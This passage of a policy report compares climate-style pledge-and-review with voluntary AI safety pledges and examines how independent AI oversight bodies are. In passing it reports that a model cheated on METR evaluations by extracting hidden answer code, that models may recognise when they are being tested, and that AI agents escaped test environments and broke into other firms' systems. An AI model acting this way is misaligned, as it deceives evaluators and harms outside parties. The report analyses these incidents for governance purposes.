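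Even for the nine declared models, a test result can depend heavily on how the test is scored. In June 2026, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its time horizon was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, but over 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, which is beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable.

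METR had other evidence and still concluded that the model wasn't far beyond its rivals. But if Norland reported only "tested, 11 hours", foreign reviewers would learn very little. They would also need to know what the testers were free to publish. OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR says the company's review changed none of its conclusions, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share, and that models may recognise when someone is testing them.

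The incident log is also hard to interpret. Suppose a model damages a customer's systems on Monday, engineers notice on Thursday, and company lawyers decide two weeks later that the incident was serious. If the 72-hour deadline starts with the lawyers' decision, a report filed more than two weeks after the damage is still on time. A rise in reported incidents is also harder to interpret than a rise in reported emissions. If the log grows from 14 incidents to 40 the following year, Norland may have become more dangerous, better at noticing accidents, or more honest about them.

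Norland must then write its second pledge. It could raise its testing threshold to 4 × 10²⁶ because training runs have grown fourfold, and argue that it still tests the same share of the frontier. A critic could reply that models as capable as last year's are now exempt. In climate policy, a weaker emissions target is plainly a step back, but to judge whether Norland's higher threshold is one, the reviewers would have to know whether last year's models had turned out to be safe.

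The stocktake would have to consider Norland's nine tests alongside another country's three stricter tests and a third country's promise to report incidents within 24 hours. These commitments can't be added into a total. A scientific panel could compare them and say whether the overall effort seemed adequate, but its answer would be a judgement rather than a calculation, so governments that disliked it could dispute it more easily.

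The exercise would still give Norland a testing institute, a law and a record that journalists and legislators could use. Developers elsewhere could learn from its 14 incidents. The pledge would do much less to reassure a rival that suspected Norland of hiding its best model.

### Differences that help and differences that hurt

In some ways, a Paris-style agreement would be easier for AI than for climate. Paris had to accommodate almost 200 governments, whereas an agreement between two could cover most of what matters for frontier AI. The reviewers' workload would also be manageable, since the UN panel's figures imply 107 notable models worldwide in 2025, and a threshold for review would exclude many of them.

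Testing AI models also benefits the country that does it. Most of the benefit of cutting a tonne of emissions goes to other countries, but a government that finds a dangerous flaw in a domestic model protects its own hospitals and power grid first. It therefore has some reason to keep a testing pledge whatever its rivals do. But it might have tested without any agreement, so high compliance wouldn't prove that the agreement had worked.

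An agreement with so few decisive parties is also fragile. The Paris Agreement could survive without the United States, but an AI agreement meant mainly to secure mutual restraint between the United States and China could not. Peer pressure also works differently between two rivals, since each can dismiss the other's criticism as self-interested.

Private companies matter in climate policy as well as in AI. They emit much of the world's carbon dioxide, and governments still make national pledges and then regulate them. Companies can also make their own promises, as American AI executives did in the "morally binding" White House accord that Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026) reported. A more important difference is that a government can estimate emissions from national fuel statistics without seeing inside each factory, but it can't estimate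 an unreleased model's capabilities in the same way. It may therefore make promises about its companies without knowing what their models can do.

Secrecy makes this worse between countries. A power station's emissions are rarely a military secret, and outsiders can estimate them from the fuel it burns. Details of a frontier model may be valuable to competitors and foreign armed forces. *After Paris* (Perlo, 2025) identifies national security rivalry and the concentration of computing power as the main points where the comparison with climate talks fails.

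Being first also matters much more in AI than in climate policy. In *Why AGI is not like climate change*, act65 (2025) argues that most cooperation problems get easier with time, because the damage from selfishness becomes visible and restraint starts to look worthwhile. With artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, the damage may come too late for anyone to learn from it, and the reward for not cooperating may be enormous. This argument is plausible for the most extreme scenarios but less convincing for AI in general, since cyberattacks and smaller accidents can give governments repeated, visible warnings.

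How much a country loses through restraint also depends on what its government pledges. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a time-horizon evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks. A developer that delays a release by two weeks loses some sales and a little of its lead, but one that accepts a cap on compute may lose its competitive position altogether. The race is therefore a much stronger objection to demanding pledges than to a promise of outside testing.

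Finally, partial participation can still reduce risk, although people often conclude that it is useless because one developer might cause a disaster on its own. Suppose ten developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 9.6%. If nine of them cut their own risk to 0.1% and the tenth does nothing, the total falls to 1.9%. That is a drop of about 80%, nearly the same as the drop in total emissions if nine of ten equally polluting countries cut theirs by 90%.

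If the holdout is reckless, with a 10% risk, the same effort by the other nine developers lowers the total risk only from 17.8% to 10.8%. Reckless developers may be the most likely to stay outside the agreement, or to find a government that will write them an easy pledge. An AI stocktake would therefore have to look for the riskiest developer, whereas the climate stocktake can concentrate on total emissions.

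### How often governments would have to meet

Paris runs on a five-year cycle. The UN panel cites a study which found that the length of certain software tasks that leading AI agents can complete has doubled every four to seven months. If that continued, a model that could handle an eight-hour task when governments wrote their pledges would have successors like these:

| Doubling time | Doublings in one year | Task length after one year | Doublings in five years | Task length after five years |
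|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.7 | 26 hours | 8.6 | About 3,000 hours, or 1.5 working years |
| 4 months | 3 | 64 hours | 15 | About 260,000 hours, or 130 working years |

The last column is not a forecast, because the trend may slow or speed up. The trend also describes a 50% success rate on tidy software tasks, which are easier for AI than most real work. METR (2026) estimated the doubling time at 196 days over its full dataset, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. At the 89-day rate, five years would contain about 20 doublings.

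Today's capability tests would become unreliable long before the end of a five-year review cycle. METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours with its current tasks, and a model with an eight-hour time horizon is one doubling away from that limit. A pledge based on today's test could therefore become unmeasurable within seven months. Governments that make pledges about capabilities would need someone with the authority to replace the tests between reviews.

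Annual reviews would be a large improvement, since governments would face two or three doublings between reviews rather than nine to fifteen, but governments would still be working with old information. If Norland took six months after the end of the year to write its report and the experts took another six to review it, the discussion would cover models one to two years old.

Governments could also tie the timing of reviews to events. Possible triggers include a serious incident, a model passing a particular test of hacking or biological knowledge, or a fourfold increase in the size of the largest training run. At the recent pace of growth, the training-run trigger would bring a review about once a year, or less often if growth slowed. But the government or company under review usually knows first that a trigger has been met, and has a reason to keep quiet. Public release is the hardest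 trigger to hide, though by then the company may already have used the model internally for months.

An agreement can combine fast and slow procedures. Developers could report incidents within days, governments could report annually, and a scientific body could update the evidence whenever it changed. The UN panel already plans to update its report during the year and publish briefs on particular subjects. Changing the rules is harder, because governments dislike giving that power away. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is a precedent. A large majority of its members can tighten controls on chemicals it already covers, and the change binds the rest without their having to ratify it.

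### A framework now and protocols later

Governments that can't yet agree on details sometimes sign a framework convention, which sets objectives and general duties and creates a regular conference of its members. The members then negotiate more specific agreements, usually called protocols. The UN climate convention of 1992, for example, led to both the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, by Villalobos and Maas, examines whether this method would suit AI.

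Some see two main attractions in a Paris-style convention for AI. It could keep the United States and China in one regime by offering one side vague commitments on safety and the other vague commitments on sharing AI's benefits. Otherwise, each might form its own group of countries. A convention would also let governments delay detailed rules until they understood the technology better, which matters because states rarely manage to amend a multilateral treaty after agreeing to it.

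The obvious drawback is delay. Kyoto came into force 11 years after the climate convention did, and Paris 22 years after. Villalobos and Maas add that the need for a framework is a sign of political stalemate, so the protocols are likely to be difficult too. They also expect some governments to treat the framework's vague minimum as all they have to do. The ozone treaties are the encouraging exception, with less than three years between the framework and the Montreal Protocol, though even three years would span five to nine doublings. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes Montreal's success to clear scientific agreement about the danger, the existence of alternative technologies, and money and technology for poorer countries. AI negotiators could also offer poorer countries money and technology, but they have much less agreement about the danger, and no substitute for frontier AI that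 would give a country the same power at lower risk.

Villalobos and Maas therefore recommend a hybrid. Where states already agree, the convention itself would contain specific obligations and a way to verify them from the start. On other issues, it would stay general but list the protocols that members must negotiate, perhaps with deadlines. Cass-Beggs and colleagues' *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (2024) had already proposed that governments swiftly adopt a convention with a protocol on threats to global safety and security.

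A list with deadlines would prevent members from forgetting a subject, but it would only oblige them to negotiate, and they could extend the deadline if they hadn't agreed. The convention would have more effect if some obligations applied from the day it came into force. Incident reporting is a good candidate because each country gains from hearing about the others' accidents. For the more contentious protocols, Perlo suggests drafting text before anyone is ready to sign it. The Paris Agreement took 21 annual climate conferences to produce, but if a serious AI accident suddenly made governments willing to bargain, they might have only weeks before their attention moved on. With a draft already written, they could spend those weeks negotiating its terms.

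## What voluntary AI pledges have delivered so far

Since 2023, AI companies have made several rounds of public promises about frontier AI, usually at a government's request. These promises are the closest thing to a trial of the Paris Agreement's pledge-and-review system for AI. The trial is imperfect because most of the promises came from companies, whereas states make the pledges under the Paris Agreement. But a national pledge on AI would consist largely of promises about what companies will do, so it matters whether companies have kept their existing promises.

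### The Seoul commitments

At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments had arranged. Four more joined later. The 20 included the main American developers and three Chinese ones, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to explain how the company would test for severe risks, at what threshold it would consider a risk intolerable, and what it would do as a model approached that threshold. If a company could not keep the risk below its threshold, it promised not to develop or deploy the model. No government or other body had the job of checking whether the companies kept these promises.

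The deadline worked fairly well. By March 2025, 12 of the 20 companies had published a framework. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had one before Seoul, so the commitments did not prompt those. But Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and several others published theirs in the weeks around the Paris summit, which suggests that the deadline prompted them. xAI published only a draft in time and promised a final version within three months, but it took six. None of the Chinese signatories was among the 12.

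The frameworks themselves were weak. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored all 12 against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all 12 frameworks would have scored 52%. The criteria are stricter than the text the companies signed, so the scores do not measure how well companies kept their promises. However, the paper also found that almost no framework specified a level of capability at which development would pause, an issue that the companies' promises in Seoul did cover.

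Jennifer Wang and colleagues' *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on promises made to the Biden administration from 2023, using only what the companies had disclosed. The average score was a little over half, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. On protecting model weights from theft, 11 of the 16 scored zero. Those zeros show that outsiders couldn't tell whether the companies had kept their word, not that they had broken it, since a company may guard its weights well while keeping its defences secret. For a rival government, that uncertainty is nearly as bad as a broken promise.

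Disputes about the Seoul commitments went unresolved because no official reviewer had the authority to settle them. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public, but it did not publish a safety report until weeks later. In August, 60 British members of parliament accused the company of breaking its promise to be transparent. Google answered that it was meeting its commitments. The Seoul text set no deadline for safety reports.

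Companies could also loosen their frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its own to let it relax some requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its 2023 promise not to train more powerful models unless it already had adequate safeguards for them. Each company wanted to avoid being the only one to hold back, much like the countries in Barrett's account of why deep treaties lose members.

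### The Hiroshima questionnaire

The G7, a group of large rich democracies, began the Hiroshima AI Process under Japan's presidency in 2023. The process produced a code of conduct with 11 actions for developers of advanced AI, such as testing models before release and investing in security. In February 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that works on economic policy, opened a standard questionnaire in which companies could describe how they followed the code. It published 20 reports that spring. Participants included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and several Japanese firms. Taking part is voluntary, and the OECD publishes the answers without auditing them.

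The Hiroshima reports all answer the same questionnaire, so it is easy to look up the same subject in each one, but the answers are mostly prose and hard to compare. One company might write that outside experts test its models before release, and another that it runs a rigorous adversarial testing programme. A reader could not tell from this which company tests more, or whether either has ever delayed a release because of a result. Climate reports are comparable because governments count tonnes of emissions by an agreed method.

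The G7 updated the questionnaire in May 2026, around the time its digital ministers met. The leaders had lunch with the heads of several AI companies at their Évian summit in June, but Tanner and colleagues point out that the leaders' texts did not mention the Hiroshima process. Publicity is the only pressure this kind of scheme has, and the leaders missed an obvious chance to use it.

### The White House Accord

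On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term "Super Intelligence" for AI. The Accord followed a series of incidents in which models got out of test environments or into other organisations' systems. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports four such incidents at Anthropic and others at OpenAI and Meta.

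Under the Accord, each company sets up four layers of checks. Suppose a model under test gets onto the server of an unrelated business. The company's internal controls, which cover hacking as well as biological and chemical threats, should detect this. If they don't, a separate internal team should find out why and get the fault fixed. An external auditor or evaluator then independently assesses whether the controls work. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company deals with the problem. None of these layers involves telling the government, the server's owner or the public.

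The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards as models improve, according to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which quotes the text at length. The Accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

The original text contained no dates, but the six companies agreed some with officials from the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, at a meeting on 3 December. Each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a White House statement that the companies "will aim"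 to have their board committees meet to review compliance by the same January date.

Oddly, each company will hire an auditor a month before it has to settle the standards the auditor is supposed to check. The board committee may then meet before any audit has taken place, in which case it can confirm that the company has set up the system but not that it works. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Because the standards are internal, six companies could meet the January deadline with six different standards, much as countries write their own climate plans.

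The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that Trump also said in September he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, but named no candidates. He does not appear to have appointed the board since. The task force has taken on the follow-up instead. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and officials rather than independent experts represented it at the December meeting. Ten weeks after the signing, the Accord had produced a set of dates and a government body that asks about progress, but no auditors were in place and no audit report was due.

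Much will depend on who the auditors are. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the Accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire the firm that helped design its controls, agree on a narrow scope and receive a favourable report, and it would have kept its promise as fully as a company that invited a thorough examination. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited audits of AI systems and would profit from stricter rules about who may do them, but the criticism is sound. The Seoul frameworks had a similar problem, because companies could satisfy the same commitment with documents of very different quality.

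### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the French-led Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States, China, Google and Meta were not among the original signatories. Macron later gave a higher count, which suggests that others joined after the launch. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to have outsiders test models "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

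The promise about testing is almost impossible to break because it applies only "where appropriate". A company that releases an untested model can say that testing wasn't appropriate, and nobody else has the right to decide. The promise to share alerts is more useful, and it will be fairly easy to judge by whether the other signatories hear about the next serious incident through an alert or from the news.

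### How the pledges compare with the Paris Agreement

| Feature of the Paris Agreement | Seoul commitments | Hiroshima reports | White House Accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared goal | None; each company sets its own risk thresholds | A common code of conduct, with no measurable goal | None beyond controls that work as intended | None; no common limits on risk |
| Common reporting format | No | Yes, a questionnaire | No; reports go to each company's board | None announced |
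| Outside review | Unofficial, by researchers | None; the OECD publishes the answers unaudited | An auditor that the company hires | Testing "where appropriate" |
| Progression rule | No | No | Regular updates to standards, which need not be stricter | No |
| Fixed cycle | One deadline, in February 2025 | Yearly updates, if companies choose | First deadlines only, to January 2027 | No |

No arrangement in the table has all five features, and none has a real progression rule. The Paris Agreement's progression rule has done little to speed up emissions cuts, but it at least makes a government that weakens its climate target look bad. OpenAI and Anthropic broke no rule of the Seoul commitments when they loosened their frameworks.

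The Accord's outside review could turn out stronger than the Paris Agreement's. Climate reviewers work from what a government sends them, whereas an auditor inside a company could in principle examine test records, interview engineers and try the controls. But the company chooses the auditor, pays for the work and receives the results. A government that joined an AI version of the Paris Agreement could submit something like the Accord, almost unchanged, as its national pledge. Foreign reviewers could then confirm that each of the six companies had an auditor, but they would learn what the auditors found only if the companies published it.

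Membership also varies between schemes. Google and Meta signed the Accord but not the Paris Call, and Microsoft did the reverse. Only the Seoul commitments included Chinese developers, and those developers did not produce frameworks with the rest. Companies can therefore choose the promises that suit them. This freedom probably helped each scheme attract signatories, as Gilligan's argument about letting members choose their own levels would predict, but it also means that no single set of promises covers all the frontier developers.

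Voluntary AI pledges have worked best when companies promised to publish something by a deadline, such as the safety frameworks they rushed out before the Paris AI summit, and worst when they promised restraint. Climate pledges have a similar record.

### Do pledges prepare the way for law or replace it?

The signatories of the Accord wrote that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". If that happens, companies will have learned during the voluntary stage what an audit costs and which controls work, and legislators can then require measures they know are workable.

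Law has followed voluntary AI pledges before. A year to the day before the Accord, California's governor signed a law that requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical incidents to the state, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Most of the companies it covers had already written such a framework after the Seoul summit, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also asks its signatories for one. The California law added little to the frameworks, but a company that ignores its own framework now risks a fine as well as criticism.

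AI companies' 2023 promises to the White House have a less encouraging history. President Biden followed them within months with the executive order on reporting large training runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A new president can undo rules that rest on an executive order as quickly as he can withdraw the United States from the Paris Agreement.

Other people see the Accord as a substitute for law. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) writes that it makes self-regulation Washington's formal response to the recent safety failures. In *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, Robles (2026) reports that the vice president said on the day of the signing that the administration preferred to work with AI companies instead of regulating them. Even the participants disagree about whether the Accord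 is enough. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the job as done.

John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett's *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000) found that American companies reduced their releases of toxic chemicals more where the threat of regulation was greater. Voluntary restraint can save a company money if it makes a law less likely. In a hypothetical case, a law that would cost a company $100 million a year has a 40% chance of passing, so its expected cost is $40 million a year. If a voluntary programme costing $30 million a year cuts that chance to 5%, the law's expected cost falls to $5 million and the company saves $5 million a year overall. But if the public loses interest and the chance drops to 5% anyway, the programme saves nothing, and the company has a reason to neglect it.

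A pledge that replaces law can still restrain companies as long as the threat of law is credible. Without that threat it may achieve little, as the American chemical industry shows. The industry set up a programme called Responsible Care after a gas leak at a plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), by Andrew King and Michael Lenox, found that members of the programme improved their environmental performance more slowly than companies outside it. At the time the programme had no outside audits or explicit penalties. The Accord has no penalties either, but it does provide for audits, which is a reason to expect more from it.

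The threat of regulation was considerable when the companies signed. A Reuters/Ipsos poll that September found that 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and congressional elections were five weeks away. If all six companies hire an auditor by 31 December, that would be equally consistent with preparing for regulation and trying to avoid it, so meeting the early deadlines would reveal little about their motives. The White House set these deadlines a month after the elections, which is slightly more informative because it suggests that the Accord was more than a campaign gesture.

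The companies' lobbying would be better evidence of whether they are treating the Accord as preparation for a law or as a replacement for one. The signatories could support a bill that would make the four layers compulsory, or they could tell legislators that the Accord makes such a bill unnecessary. A company that already pays for audits has some interest in a law that makes its competitors pay too.

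They already have a bill to support or oppose. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) is a discussion draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would require transparency and third-party audits, and would block state laws on AI development for three years, according to the government relations firm ML Strategies. The draft dates from June, so the Accord did not inspire it. Passing a federal law would not settle the matter, because the effect would depend on its terms. A law that required audits at least as strict as the state rules it displaced would advance regulation, but one that blocked the state laws and left audits to the Accord would replace existing binding rules with voluntary promises.

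The standards due in January will be further evidence of whether voluntary pledges can produce something legislators can use. Legislators could copy a common standard with agreed definitions, published methods and minimum qualifications for auditors, but they could do little with six confidential documents that use different terms.

A bad audit would be the best test of whether a pledge leads towards law. Suppose that in the summer of 2027 an auditor concludes that a company's controls would not have caught a model breaking into outside systems, and the company wants to release its next model anyway. If the finding reaches the government and officials draft a rule in response, the pledge will have done so. But if the finding stays with the board committee and the company releases the model, the public may never know that there was anything to regulate.

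## What makes an oversight body independent

The auditors under the White House Accord may be honest and skilled, but outsiders have little reason to take that on trust when the companies choose and pay them. Five questions help to show how independent an oversight body is:

- Who appoints its leaders, and who can dismiss them?
- Who pays for it?
- Who supplies its information?
- Who can block its findings or decisions?
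- Does it have its own technical staff?

A national regulator needs independence from the companies it oversees, but it can do its job even if its own government appoints its head. An international AI body would also need independence from its host country's government and from any one group of allies. Otherwise Chinese officials would treat its inspectors as American agents, or American officials would treat them as Chinese agents.

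One or two weaknesses can undo an oversight body's independence, even if it is strong in other respects. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has its own inspectors and laboratory, and in 2000 its members unanimously re-elected its head, José Bustani. Two years later the United States, which paid more than a fifth of the budget, wanted him removed and threatened to withhold its contribution. The members dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. A tribunal ruled in 2003 that the dismissal was unlawful, but by then his successor had been in office for a year.

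### The UN's scientific panel

Governments argued about who would control the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, even though it has no power over anyone. Oweke, a former negotiator for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the talks in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The bloc wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and have more say in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Nearly everyone wanted to keep the big technology companies at a distance.

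Under the resolution that founded the panel, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Secretary-General proposes 40 members after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may work for the UN. The resolution has no procedure for dismissing a member, but the Assembly can reconsider the whole panel at a review due in 2027.

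These rules did not satisfy the United States, which forced a recorded vote on the appointments in February 2026 and lost 117 to 2, with only Paraguay on its side, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Ukraine abstained and raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert nominated by Russia. The Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, reported that the American delegate said the United States would not "cede authority over AI" to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and complained about the "nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the members. The panel has two American members and two Chinese ones, and it cannot tell any government what to do. If the United States considers that too much foreign influence, an inspectorate would face a much harder vote.

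The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also has members from industry. Its *Panel Members* list includes people who work for Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce, and a managing director at Sberbank, Russia's largest bank. Oweke doubts that the panel can avoid industry influence when four of its 40 experts work mainly for big American technology firms, some of which are accused of suppressing unfavourable research by their own employees.

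Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) published the most detailed criticism, *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, a week after the panel's first report. They noted that the panel named its donors in the report (Germany, Japan, Spain and the private Omidyar Network Fund) but gave no amounts or conditions. The members had to disclose their interests to the UN, but the report did not include their declarations. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable public database. The critics also pointed out that the panel warned against relying on developers' assessments of their own systems, but then relied heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them. They did not allege capture, and Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating such a panel.

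They also complained about the secretariat. Governments had not wanted the UN's technology office to run it, according to Oweke, but that office now coordinates it under Amandeep Singh Gill, the envoy who has also been promoting the planned UN framework on AI risk. The panel responded in September. Its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) stated that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that the UN does not review or approve the findings, but did not address the amounts, the donors' conditions or the members' declarations. Four days later the British outlet Byline Times (2026), which had written about the panel's ties to funders of OpenAI and Anthropic, reported that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

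The first short brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI shows why an oversight body's sources of information matter. The brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, examined how AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel has no right to demand records, so it relied on what the two companies had disclosed, an investigation by METR and wider research. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) objected that the brief treated the break-in mainly as a fault in the model, when OpenAI had built, trained and failed to contain it. This is partly unfair, since the panel described neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson. But a body that could read OpenAI's internal messages and interview its engineers could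 better judge how much of the fault was the company's.

The panel makes no recommendations. When a journalist asked why it had not called for an international body to examine models before release, its co-chairs replied that recommendations would politicise the work and damage the panel's ability to supply evidence, according to a United Nations transcript of the briefing. Co-chair Maria Ressa said the report was usable "in Washington and Beijing and Manila" because it did not prescribe policy. She also called it "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because 40 people had to agree on it. No government can block the panel's findings, but its members' search for agreement can weaken them. Tucker and colleagues would have preferred the report to set out where the experts disagreed.

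### Letting governments approve the science

Governments have much more control over the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). They help choose the questions, review drafts and approve the Summary for Policymakers line by line with the scientists in the room. The scientists can refuse wording that contradicts the full report, but they cannot keep a true sentence in the summary if a government insists on objecting to it. In 2014, governments removed charts that grouped countries' emissions by income. The material stayed in the underlying documents, which far fewer people read.

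In return, governments cannot easily disown a summary that their own delegates approved. This helps negotiations considerably, because delegates don't have to start by arguing about whether the planet is warming. The UN's AI panel has more freedom, but a government that dislikes its findings can say that it never agreed to them.

The IPCC's procedure would be too slow for AI. Oweke puts its assessment cycle at six to seven years and says that approval has become harder as climate change has become more political. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested a milder arrangement, in which experts would write the annual report and a separate advisory council could review it and add footnotes. Readers would then see both the finding and any government's objection to it.

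The power to block matters even more for a body that investigates particular countries. If an AI inspectorate needed every member's consent to report a violation, the accused government could block the report. But under a simple majority rule, a government with few allies might expect to lose the vote regardless of the evidence.

### OpenAI's proposals for an American-led body

On 13 May 2026, hours before President Trump met President Xi Jinping, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the company would support a global AI body led by the United States with China as a member. He argued that the United States could use its technical lead to create one, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026).

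Sam Altman made a related proposal in the Financial Times in July. He called for a forum of governments, independent technical experts and others that would set standards and give "expert and impartial analysis of capabilities and risks", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). The forum would also restrain AI companies from racing unsafely and make the technology available to countries and companies that followed the rules. Altman cited the IAEA, aviation safety rules and international financial standards as models.

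Two weeks later, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) described how such a framework might grow. American states would pass similar laws, Congress would turn them into a national standard, and the United States would extend it abroad as an approach "built on democratic values". The federal government would lead the testing of the most advanced models, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, would have a central role. The article does not mention China.

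China seems unlikely to join on those terms. If CAISI did the international testing as well, DeepSeek or Alibaba would have to hand unreleased models to an agency of the government that restricts their access to chips. In return, China would get access to mostly American technology, which Washington could withdraw. Neither Altman nor Lehane has explained who would appoint the forum's leaders, who would pay for it or whether the United States could veto its findings. American officials would hardly accept a forum led by China in which Chinese officials tested Anthropic's models. Washington is similarly suspicious of China's World AI Cooperation Organization.

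OpenAI's position is also awkward. Lehane writes that the company is in talks with the administration and others helping to shape the federal testing framework. A developer has good reason to contribute what it knows, but if that framework became the basis of an international standard, OpenAI would have helped write the rules for its foreign competitors.

Simon Chesterman and Wendy Hall, who were both involved in the former UN advisory body on AI, thought Altman's forum would be better than nothing but noted that he had left out the UN. In their reply, *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (2026), they proposed an independent international AI agency. It would support common testing standards, collect evidence and help governments share information about severe risks, but would not license every model. Countries such as Britain, France, India, Japan and Singapore could start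 it, so that the United States and China could not block the process.

### The case for a powerful founder

Such an agency could be independent of both leading AI powers, but at first it would have very few frontier developers to examine. The best argument for American leadership is that somebody has to pay the costs of starting an institution and persuade others to join, and the strongest state often has the most to gain from doing so. The economist Charles Kindleberger argued in 1973 that the depression of the 1930s was so severe partly because no country was both able and willing to stabilise the world economy. After the Second World War, the United States was both, and it led the founding of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank.

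The IAEA also began with an American proposal, which President Eisenhower made in 1953. Its first director general was a former US congressman. The Soviet Union joined anyway, after helping to negotiate the agency's statute and securing a seat on its board. No later director general has come from the United States or Russia.

An earlier American plan, proposed in 1946, would have created an international authority to control dangerous nuclear activities, but the United States would give up its own bombs only once the controls were in place. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, partly because it expected the United States and its allies to dominate the authority.

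The two cases suggest that a rival can accept a body started by the strongest state if the rival has a real share in running it. The IAEA also required much less of the Soviet Union than the 1946 plan would have, so shared control was probably not the only reason the Soviets accepted it. For AI, the United States could convene the first talks and pay much of the early budget, while the founding treaty gave the United States and China equal seats and required the director to come from a third country. OpenAI's phrase "US-led" could describe that arrangement or one in which Washington stays in charge, and China's response would probably depend on which it was.

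### Power without independence

A body can have a lot of power over frontier AI without being independent, as the US government has shown. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, set up a classified process for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before release. Tanner and colleagues note that the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing and does not directly mention testing. It puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency in the lead, and gives only a consultative role to the standards institute that houses CAISI. CAISI already had voluntary testing agreements with five developers, and it was unclear how the two schemes would fit together.

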